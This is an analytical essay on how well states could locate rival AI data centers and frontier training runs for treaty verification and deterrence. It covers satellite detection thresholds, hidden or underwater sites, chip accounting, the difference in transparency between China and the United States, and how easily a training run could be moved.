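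In 1957 the US Air Force badly misjudged the Soviet missile program, predicting that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of an essay in *Foreign Policy*, explains that the Air Force based its prediction on what Soviet factories could produce. Estimates of Chinese AI based on chip supplies carry a similar risk, because they show what China could train rather than what it is training. The essay instead suggests that Washington is paying too much attention to the most advanced models while Beijing concentrates on spreading AI through its economy. If so, American analysts could be looking for a decisive training run that China has not planned.

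Evidence about what China knows of American AI comes mostly from American complaints about theft. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). This testimony is evidence that China is trying hard, but it doesn't establish that Chinese intelligence could follow an American training run week by week. Former officials who want more money or authority for counterintelligence also have a reason to stress the danger.

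China may also be able to learn what the United States is looking for. The New York Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reports that the CIA and at least two other agencies discovered an intrusion into an open-source intelligence system. Investigators suspected China but had not confirmed it, and officials said no classified material was at risk. But if such a system stores American analysts' searches and saved satellite images, even that unclassified material could show a rival which of its data centers the analysts had been watching.

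## How small or well hidden could a training site be?

A rival that learned which of its data centers foreign analysts were watching could move its most important work to a site they had missed. A small site might escape notice because it needs less of the power and cooling equipment that makes a big one conspicuous. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, examines how small a site must be for each detection method to fail. For satellites, it puts the threshold at about 10 MW, provided nobody is trying to hide the site.

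### What disappears as a site shrinks

Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, which they put at roughly 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW.

A building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents can be unremarkable and as small as 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. The cooling equipment is more conspicuous. It consists of rows of tall cooling towers on the ground or a large water-cooled chiller plant, which is economical only above 5 to 10 MW. Buildings that need cooling towers are usually much larger. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. Three percent of a million small buildings is still 30,000, but many of those will have a modest unit on the roof. A row of towers beside a small building therefore justifies a closer look.

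A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would have no cooling towers. Manufacturers' standard designs for a 1 MW data center use air-cooled chillers, as do hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices.

A site with 100 H100-equivalents doesn't need chillers. It fits in a 12-meter container with no distinguishing features on the outside, and its air conditioners are of a type found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

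Electricity records also become less useful as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Pilz and Heim's estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW. An intelligence service could study a thousand sites one by one, but it would also have to rule out other businesses that use a lot of power around the clock. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW. At 100 kW, millions of customers have similar demand. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that the utility cooperates, whereas a foreign analyst would have to steal the records.

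Small sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. Epoch AI often finds a data center's exact address by having AI tools search permits and other texts, which works only if someone has written about the place. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI accepts that some sites are too obscure for it to find, and that many sites under 100 MW could together have substantial capacity.

### The test behind the 10 MW figure

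The 10 MW figure relies heavily on one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that detects data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

The test therefore included no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence that it can't find small sites at all, because a program that found half of them would still miss four in a row one time in 16.

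The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites it covers. A program that finds 90% of large sites has a 35% chance of finding every site in a sample of ten, but only a 4% chance in a sample of 30.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a false-positive rate either, and an attacker would need one. Suppose the program wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand. In a country with a million buildings to check, it would produce a thousand false alarms, probably more than the number of large data centers there. The program would still help narrow a search, and they recommend satellite images only as a first filter, to be corroborated by other methods.

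They also do not mention any deliberately hidden test sites. They acknowledge that the threshold depends on a single analysis, and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. Other public evidence is scarce. The Federation of American Scientists says that before its own study there was no public baseline assessment of how well satellite images work for data centers. The 10 MW figure is still a plausible rough guide, mainly because cooling equipment changes at about that size.

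### Deliberate concealment

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They don't estimate how likely such a site is, and say that researchers have not studied concealment enough.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents could be hidden on the seabed. It finds power and cooling manageable, but maintenance a severe obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Not every interruption needs a repair, but common faults require someone to reseat a connector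 or clean a cable, which is impossible inside a sealed capsule.

Teague and colleagues conclude that only a state with ample resources could build an underwater training site, and that it would take a lot of money and time. They consider an underground site or one disguised as an industrial facility more likely. Existing underwater projects are also far smaller than the 150 to 200 MW the training run would need. A partly submerged data center near Shanghai, for example, was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

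A hidden site on land would be easier to repair, but it would need a steady supply of technicians and parts, and any of the technicians might talk. Its construction could also be visible even if the finished site was not. Teague and colleagues find that satellites are most useful against underwater sites while ships and shipyards are building or servicing them, and satellites are probably also most useful against hidden sites on land during large excavations. Archived images from that period would then be valuable, as they are for dating ordinary data centers.

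A state could hide a cluster inside a data center it has declared. Baker and colleagues propose checking declared data centers for hidden rooms where a state could keep undeclared chips. An attacker might have had such a building on its list for years without knowing the chips were there.

Koopmanschap and Barten hope that different methods will make up for each other's weaknesses, because a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of power. They treat images and electricity records as independent. This is reasonable for a site that happens to be inconspicuous, but a government that disguises a building will probably try to disguise its power use as well. If each method misses 30% of sites, the two together miss 9% if their failures are independent, and up to 30% if both miss the same sites. Generating power on site would keep it out of the utility's records, but the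 generators and their exhaust might be visible, as at Colossus 2.

### How many chips could be missing?

The number of chips in the world also limits the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the roughly 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI has not traced to a named company. They expect that researchers could trace many of these, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

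The bound is loose partly because it assumes that one state holds all the missing chips in one place. A million H100s would draw about a gigawatt, a hundred times the 10 MW at which satellite detection works well. Acquiring that many chips would be much easier than hiding them together.

The bound could also be too low for an attacker, because it treats a chip with a known owner as accounted for. A company known to own 500,000 chips can keep 100,000 of them at an address no outsider has identified. Epoch AI's catalog of data centers leaves about 17 million of the world's chips without an identified building. The bound could miss smuggled chips too, if ownership records still list them under their first buyer. It would be more useful to a treaty inspector than to an attacker, because a treaty would require known owners to declare where their chips are.

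The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead estimates how much computing power a state could divert in secret. Its scenario, Plan A, describes a future agreement between the United States and China to control AI development. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a 2026 post by the group, quotes its estimate that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That share of the current total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be about 20,000 to 280,000, which overlaps with the range that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out.

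The estimate assumes that the United States is already carrying out the group's proposed policies competently. Without those policies, China could presumably divert more. But the estimate doesn't include the chance that the project would be discovered later. The post says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

### With inspectors and without

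*Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected country from those that need its government's approval. An attacker can use only the first kind, but the more optimistic judgments about hidden sites rely on the second.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips using the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. They would then move the chips to data centers that each side's auditors could inspect. MIRI similarly argues that its proposed agreement would make large covert projects hard to hide. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* applies this argument to a secret network of tens of thousands of small sites. Technicians would have to visit every site, and the organizers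 could never be sure that none of them would report it. The argument is strong where the law protects technicians who speak up and inspectors can follow their leads.

Scher and Thiergart also think that verifying many AI agreements is feasible, given strong political will and some participation by the monitored countries. But they are much less hopeful about searching for secret data centers, and prefer to track chips, because the supply chain is narrow, covert sites may be hard to detect, and many small sites may be able to work together. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images to help, especially when inspectors can visit suspicious sites. But they warn that even inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden site with strong operational security.

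Inspections also make uncertain evidence much more useful. Suppose only one of 50 suspicious buildings contains the hidden cluster. An inspector can visit all 50, but an attacker with the same list has 49 wrong targets and no way to rule them out from outside.

Of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three require monitoring or a license for clusters above a certain size. One sets the threshold at 16 H100s. The other two set it by computing speed, at levels equal to the peak performance of roughly 50 and 500 H100s. Satellites can't reliably find sites this small, so enforcing these limits would depend on declarations, chip tracking and inspections.

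A state that fears a strike has good reason to refuse inspectors. They would learn exactly where an AI data center is and what it contains, which is most of what an attacker would want to know. War on the Rocks draws a parallel with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections would have offered reassurance but also a chance to spy. How many inspections each government wanted depended on a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, and the treaty they signed did not ban underground tests.

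### How large would the run need to be?

Current frontier sites are far above the 10 MW at which Clymer's program worked reliably. One large American site in Epoch AI's directory has 237 MW of IT power, almost 24 times as much. A rival hiding a run that needed that much power would have to disguise a very large site or split the run among many smaller ones.

A site below the threshold can do more each year, however, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI expects the same American site to grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW to 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. With the same gain in efficiency, a 10 MW site would go from about 8,400 H100-equivalents to about 23,000. Satellites would find 10 MW sites just as well in 2028, but each site they missed could hold more than twice as much computing power.

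Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. Suppose, for illustration, that this requirement halves each year and performance per watt improves 1.6-fold a year, the rate that Scher and Thiergart cite. The power needed to train the same model in the same time then falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. A run that needs 237 MW today would need 74 MW after one year, 23 MW after two and 7 MW after three. If only the chips improved, the power needed would take about seven years to fall below 10 MW.

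A treaty that forbids models above a fixed level of ability faces a serious problem, because the sites that inspectors must find get smaller every year. Astral Codex Ten argues that once a university laboratory's hardware can train a dangerous model, agreements between governments that don't trust each other become impossible.

It may be less of a problem for a state that wants to stop a rival from getting ahead, because that state is looking for the most capable model of its time. So far, developers have mostly used efficiency gains to train better models on more hardware. The American site's projected growth from 237 to 395 MW fits this pattern. The first project to reach superintelligence would probably need far more computing power than later ones, which could use better chips and algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a state using only a hidden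 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That calculation assumes that the agreement holds and that nearly all the other chips are monitored under it. Without an agreement, a rival could use its visible data centers for most of the research and a hidden site only for the final run.

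## Are American AI data centers easier to find than Chinese ones?

Public researchers have located a much larger share of American computing capacity than of Chinese capacity. A large American data center leaves a trail of permits, utility decisions and often lawsuits, whereas the Chinese authorities have more control over what becomes public. Secrecy explains less of the gap than one might expect, because Chinese officials and companies advertise many of their sites, but they seldom publish enough detail to work out how much computing power a site holds.

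### What each country makes public

An American data center developer needs approval from bodies it doesn't control, and their decisions create records. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports, for example, that the utilities agreed to supply Colossus in Memphis on condition that they could cut its power when the grid was strained. Environmental and civil rights groups then challenged the site's gas turbines under the Clean Air Act. Opponents of a data center have a strong reason to uncover details its owner would rather keep private. According to CNN's reporting, retold in Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, China has no public opposition to data centers, so this source of information doesn't exist there.

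Secrecy around American data centers mostly hides who the customer is. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements and apply for permits through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. This can hide the company behind a project for months, but it doesn't hide the building. Rental agreements can stay secret much longer, though some become public. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* says that Anthropic leases roughly 325,000 GPUs from xAI for $1.25 billion a month, that Google has contracted for about 110,000 more, and that the US government runs classified work on xAI's machines. A foreign analyst could learn from this who the tenants are, but not which of them is training a frontier model at a given moment.

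American records can also overstate what gets built. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers", whose backers ask utilities for power without firm plans to build. Real projects may also grow more slowly than expected. In January 2026 GlobeSt reported that Meta's Prometheus site would exceed 1,360 MW by late 2026, but in late November Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 676 MW, which implies at most about 950 MW for the whole facility.

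Chinese local governments want investment, and state media present data centers as a national achievement, so neither has much reason to hide an ordinary commercial site. Streetlights in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, carry the slogan "China Cloud Valley", according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). The authorities there count 62 data center projects at various stages, and a local Party official told the Spanish news agency EFE what data centers pay for electricity. In Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, CNN saw the names of Huawei and the data center operator VNET on the buildings, although guards scanned workers' faces at the gates. Local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai even approved data centers that were to use restricted Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*.

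Companies also reveal information about their own sites. The Next Web notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed its reported plan for a data center in Ulanqab. But Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that the company advertised for a senior data center maintenance engineer there. The advertisement supports what unnamed sources said about the city, but almost 90 data centers are planned there, so an analyst would still have to work out which building was DeepSeek's.

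Such announcements are much better evidence of a project's location than of its size. In August 2026 Global Times announced that a campus built by the energy company Envision had begun operating in Ulanqab. It had a planned capacity of 2 GW and could support a million GPUs. According to Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*, which summarizes an Al Jazeera investigation using satellite images, the first phase reached customers in late October with about 200 MW, a tenth of the planned power. At 1.5 kW per chip, roughly what Huawei's chips need, that could run about 130,000 chips.

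Reports on Chinese data centers sometimes omit even the location. The original source for Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*, for example, didn't disclose where the site is. A full 1 GW site would need around half a million chips or more, while Huawei shipped about 812,000 in all of the previous year. Tom's Hardware points out that China can build a shell of this size much faster than it can make the chips to fill it, so the site probably had far less computing power than the 1 GW figure suggests.

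### How much have researchers found?

The best public test of the difference is Epoch AI's directory of AI data centers. It began with 13 sites, all in the United States, and had grown to 99 by late November 2026. As of December 3, Epoch AI estimated that the directory covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. This is three times the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported, so the number of chips without an identified building has fallen considerably since then.

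Most of the sites are American. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch AI's data, counted three Chinese sites among the 86 in the directory in September. By November there were at least four:

- Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at a campus that its operator describes as handling requests related to training. It lists ByteDance as both the owner of the chips and the user, but marks both as speculative.
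- Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000.
- Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates 32,000, using only two high-resolution satellite images.
- Huawei's campus in Wuhu has fewer than 100,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

Together these four sites have between 236,000 and 336,000 H100-equivalents, or 13% to 19% of the capacity in China. That capacity is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power China can use, minus what Chinese companies rent abroad. The American sites in the directory probably account for a little under 60% of American capacity, assuming that nine-tenths of the capacity in the directory is in the United States and that the country has 72% of the world's total.

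Globaia attributes the small number of Chinese sites to the limits of what open sources can verify. But Epoch AI also started its search in the United States and has had less time to look elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the directory generally includes sites that will eventually have about 100 MW of IT power, but it makes some allowance for the uneven search by using a lower threshold outside the United States.

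The size of American sites may matter just as much. A researcher who found only the five with the most computing power would have located about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, roughly a third of American capacity. The largest of the four Chinese sites has less than a tenth as much computing power as Colossus 2. Even if China published every permit, its capacity would take longer to catalog because it is spread across more, smaller sites.

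Researchers also withhold some of what they find about China, so the public record understates what they know. *GPU Clusters*, an older Epoch AI database by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, leaves out the names and links for Chinese entries and rounds their figures to one significant digit to protect its sources. National intelligence agencies surely know more than independent researchers do. China's agencies start with an advantage because they can read public American permits and lawsuits.

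### Huawei's data center in Horinger

The most detailed public analysis of a Chinese AI site is Ben Cottier's November 6, 2026 report for Epoch AI on Horinger. Huawei announced the data center, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, and an official ceremony marked the start of construction in October 2023, so nobody had to search for it. Satellite images show that builders cleared land for three zones at the same time. Only two later gained enough cooling equipment for AI.

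Epoch AI had better evidence of activity here than at VNET's campus in Ulanqab, where it assumed that buildings opened about three months after their structures were complete. Many satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored traces in the image. Epoch AI saw these traces on the cooling towers of Building 1 in June 2025. In March 2026 it saw water vapor above the same towers, but none above Building 4, where a crane was still at work. By May the fans on Building 4 were turning and cars were parked in front. Building 5 followed in August. At Zhangbei, some fan openings had snow in them and others didn't, which suggested that the snow-covered chillers were off and that warm air from the others had melted the snow.

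Epoch AI estimates that the three operating buildings in Horinger have 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, from about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Xataka reports that Epoch AI compared its power estimate with the capacity of the substation, 304 MW, and of the backup generators, 230 MW. Both capacities are consistent with the estimate, but also with a considerably higher one.

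The estimate depends heavily on how full the halls are. Xataka gives a capacity of 286 MW for the four buildings with dense cooling, including one that had not yet opened. Epoch AI expects these four to use 216 MW, because it multiplies their capacity by 76%, the share of racks reported to be occupied across the whole Horinger New Area. That average includes many other operators, and Huawei's occupancy may be very different. The three operating buildings would use about 224 MW and hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents if Huawei's halls were full, or about 112 MW and 53,000 if they were half full.

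Epoch AI also made modest corrections to its figures for this hard-to-measure site on the day it published the report. It lowered the site's estimated power from 184 to 170 MW, its estimated computing capacity from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, and its projection for 2028 from 168,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

A wrong assumption about the type of chip could cause a much larger error. Epoch AI infers the type from Huawei's chip sales, which is reasonable for a data center that Huawei owns. Zhangbei has almost the same estimated power, 169 MW, yet Epoch AI credits it with only 32,000 H100-equivalents because it thinks Alibaba uses Nvidia's weakened H20 there. If the halls held smuggled H100s, at 1,454 watts each, the same power would support about 116,000. Smuggling makes such mistakes more likely in China than in the United States, where companies can buy the best chips openly and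 often say so.

It is less certain how the Horinger site will grow than what is there now. According to a local government notice from September 2026, Building 2 had passed a completion filing, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers. It expects Building 6 in early 2028, based on how long earlier buildings took. One report mentions a second phase that could bring the campus to 50 buildings, but Epoch AI has not confirmed it. Epoch AI's entry also doesn't name a user for the chips, so an attacker would know roughly how big the site is but not whose models it trains, if it trains any.

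Horinger is also small by American standards. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. By late November Colossus 2 had grown to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which lowered that figure to 5.5%.

### What do China's official totals mean?

China publishes totals of computing power for the whole country, for regions and even for single development zones. These totals are less useful than they look, mainly because of their units. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second, but a chip can do many more operations per second with shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 reaches about 1.98 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, half that with 16-bit numbers, and only about 0.067 petaflops in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

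ABC Color reports that Inner Mongolia had 363,000 petaflops in August 2026 but doesn't give the numerical precision. This would equal about 183,000 H100s at 8 bits, 367,000 at 16 bits or 5.4 million at 32 bits. The last figure isn't credible because it exceeds the top of ChinaTalk's range for all the computing power China can use.

China's national computing figures also use different numerical precisions. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the government's 2025 target as 300 exaflops at 32-bit precision. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* gives the official total for June 2025 as 788 exaflops, but at 16-bit precision. A reader who overlooked the difference might conclude that China had reached more than double its target six months early.

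Officials in Horinger New Area report 146,000 petaflops of "intelligent computing", mainly for AI, across the area. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site there is equivalent to 160,000 petaflops at 8 bits or 80,000 at 16 bits. One site can't exceed the total for the area that contains it, so if Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, the officials are probably counting at 16 bits. The whole area would then have about 148,000 H100-equivalents, with a little over half of that at Huawei's site.

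Even with the unit settled, the totals may include chips that could never contribute to a frontier run. One company in Horinger told EFE that it sells computing power for cloud gaming and AI-generated video. Sinolytics says many of the western sites still focus on general-purpose computing and storage. Installed chips may also be idle. Tencent has estimated that Chinese computing centers use less than 30% of their GPU capacity on average.

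Outside estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 6% to 15%, largely because they count different things. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million H100-equivalents to Chinese owners, excluding smuggled and rented chips, which is almost 6% of its global total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data but measures in gigawatts and gets 11%, which makes sense because the chips China can buy or make do less computing per watt. ChinaTalk includes smuggled and rented chips and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world's total. Pilz and colleagues put China's share at 15% in May 2025, but their database covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity.

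For a state considering a strike, the difference between owning chips and having access to them matters most. Chinese developers could train a model on chips rented abroad, and destroying every data center in China would leave those chips intact.

### Chinese companies in other countries' data centers

How much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad is one of the least certain parts of the total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that US rules don't limit how much a customer can rent through the cloud, even on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese companies and, as far as the author knows, don't tell the US government either.

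Satellites can find a data center in Malaysia much as they can find one in Texas, and Epoch AI's directory already includes two in the state of Johor. But images can't show where the tenants come from. The operator knows who its customers are, and many operators are American. In a study of 775 data center projects outside the United States, American companies operated 48% by investment value. The US government could ask those companies about their Chinese customers, and probably compel them to answer. It could also order them to cut off a customer, which would be far cheaper and safer than attacking a data center in a country outside the dispute.

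It would have less influence over the companies that operate the rest. A Chinese developer that expected scrutiny could rent through a local intermediary, and even the operator might not know who was using the machines.

### What unequal visibility does to deterrence

MAIM requires each side to be able to threaten the other's projects, and the public record makes this easier for China. A Chinese official could name an American site, describe its power supply and follow its expansion from month to month. The United States is also ahead in computing power, so it is both the country China would most want to deter and the easier one to observe. An American threat against a Chinese project would rely much more on secret intelligence, which officials might not want to reveal even to make the threat believable.

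China is less transparent, so it is also harder to reassure other countries that it has no secret project. Washington can see Horinger, but the Chinese government could easily publicize some data centers and keep its most important one secret. China's shortage of chips limits how large a secret project could be. To match Colossus 2, China would have to gather about 80% of the computing power on its territory in one place, which other countries would probably notice. A smaller secret project would be much harder to rule out.

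China has a similar problem finding American data centers, despite American openness. On the assumptions above, about 6 million H100-equivalents in the United States are missing from Epoch AI's directory, compared with about 1.5 million in China. The American figure is very uncertain, because at the top of Epoch AI's interval the directory would cover nearly all American capacity. But if the central estimate is right, the American capacity that researchers using public information haven't located is several times all the AI computing power in China.

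If the American government feared an attack, it might close permit records to the public. That would make it harder for residents to object to nearby data centers, and Chinese analysts would have less evidence that those data centers were serving ordinary customers. China could offer some reassurance more easily, by stating how precise its official totals are and breaking them down by site. American analysts could compare the figures for each site with the cooling equipment and substations visible in satellite images, but a site missing from the list would remain as hard to find as before.

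## Does finding the largest cluster mean finding the decisive training run?

Satellite images and public records work best on the largest data centers, so a foreign government will usually know most about those. But a government that targets the largest site first could miss the most important training run, which may not be the biggest one. Even if that run is at the largest site today, the company may be able to move it.

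### A smaller run that produced a better model

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed the earlier, larger GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run very likely took less computation, though the exact figures are uncertain. If that is right, a foreign analyst who tried to identify OpenAI's most important model by its largest training run would have picked GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-5. OpenAI may have been disappointed with GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes the company thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

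GPT-5 could do more with less computation because of reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. They then found ways to train models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this lets a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pre-training, with post-training unchanged. The estimate is rough, and the saving varies by benchmark. Satellite images could not have shown this change because it was in the training method.

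The final training run is also only part of developing a model. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more total computation to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds, citing press reports, that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than training runs or inference. A company might therefore discover how to make its next model much better at a site that never hosts a big run.

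Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training computation, it would match pre-training in eight months, and further improvement would then need a larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training computation than GPT-4.5.

Even so, size is better at ruling sites out than at picking the right one. Epoch AI's figures imply that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than any earlier run. If H100s achieve 30% of their peak speed during training, repeating that run in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) requires

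5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.3 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 97,000 H100s

Ranking sites by size can't show which one is doing the decisive training run, because several may be large enough for it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, which would take only about 13,000 H100s. Epoch AI's directory gives specific figures for three Chinese sites, and each has more than twice that capacity, provided its buildings are suitably connected. At the upper end of the size range, Colossus 2 could in theory repeat Grok 4's run in under a week.

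### Would anyone recognize the dangerous moment?

Jason Ross Arnold made a similar argument in AI Frontiers a few weeks before Epoch AI's analysis. He thinks chips, computing power and data centers are unreliable guides to a rival's progress, because better algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised American policymakers in January 2025 and had cost much less than comparable American models.

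Arnold describes three problems besides unreliable indicators. Progress may come in a burst, too quickly for spies to report it and governments to respond. The work is spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen in the United States alone, and some of them have several sites. Spying can also cause a confrontation, because access that lets a state follow a rival's progress may also let it steal the results. The rival, in turn, has a reason to spread false information that makes it look further behind than it is.

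These problems could lead to a false alarm or a missed threat. The US government might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. Or the US might miss a new architecture that made such a stockpile unnecessary. Arnold worries that a government will fear missing a threat so much that it attacks on weak evidence, and that its rival, knowing this, will be tempted to attack first.

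The problem of speed is worse the shorter an intelligence recursion would be. Arnold considers the possibility of AI becoming superintelligent within days or even minutes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Nobody has observed a recursion, so both timelines are partly guesses. A two-month delay in a spy's report would matter much less in a recursion that lasted a year than in one that lasted six weeks.

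In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI development with a nuclear attack. A missile launch is a clear event that the other side can usually see in time to respond. AI development may never include such an event. A company can add some chips and automate a little more of its research every month, so a rival may never have a much better reason to act than it had the month before. Wildeford and Delaney add that a foreign state may be unable to judge how dangerous the model is, even if the work happens in the open. *Refining MAIM*, the MIRI essay, points out that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

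Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. Minor acts of sabotage could also warn a rival that it was getting close to the line. They think a rival that ignores the warnings, refuses to be transparent and hardens its data centers against attack has confirmed its belligerent intentions.

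The argument about ambiguity is persuasive about deterrence, because a government may hold back when it doesn't know what would provoke an attack. But it doesn't help anyone decide which building to strike, or when, once deterrence has failed. Hardening is also poor evidence of intentions, since a government that only feared an attack would do the same.

*Refining MAIM*, which MIRI published as the author's view and not the institute's, suggests drawing the red line earlier, at something easier to observe, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. An analyst would then need to estimate how many chips a building holds, which outsiders can do reasonably well, instead of predicting what a model will be able to do. The largest cluster would be a concern because of its size, whatever it was running.

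But this demand is much more ambitious because it aims to prevent advanced AI development altogether. The essay accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Today's frontier data centers might already violate the demand, in which case a state that adopted it would have to begin by demanding that its rival dismantle or shut down existing sites.

The essay also points out that the original proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to respond to a violation it can't detect, and it may need the inspections to detect it. The essay suggests that the state could threaten something other than the suspected AI project, but says this seems unprecedented and would give the rival good reason to resist what amounts to blackmail.

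### What does it take to move a run?

Even if an attacker identifies the decisive run and destroys the facility hosting it, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the rival could move the run to another facility. The rival would need a surviving checkpoint, enough compatible chips, software that works on them, and a network fast enough to connect them. It would also have to interrupt whatever those chips were doing.

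Copying the files is the easy part. A checkpoint for resuming training is larger than the weights alone, because the training software also keeps several other numbers for each weight. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the checkpoint uses 14 bytes for each, or 14 terabytes in total. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, the copy takes

14 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 1,120 seconds

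or about 19 minutes. Thirty trillion tokens of training data, at four bytes each, would take less than three hours. A company that worried about losing a site could keep copies of both elsewhere in advance.

Moving a training run to the same type of chip at the same cloud provider is probably easiest. The software already works there, and the engineers know how to divide the model among the chips. If the new cluster has a similar size and network, they might need only hours or days to restart the run. A different provider may use different storage and networking, which would take longer to set up and test.

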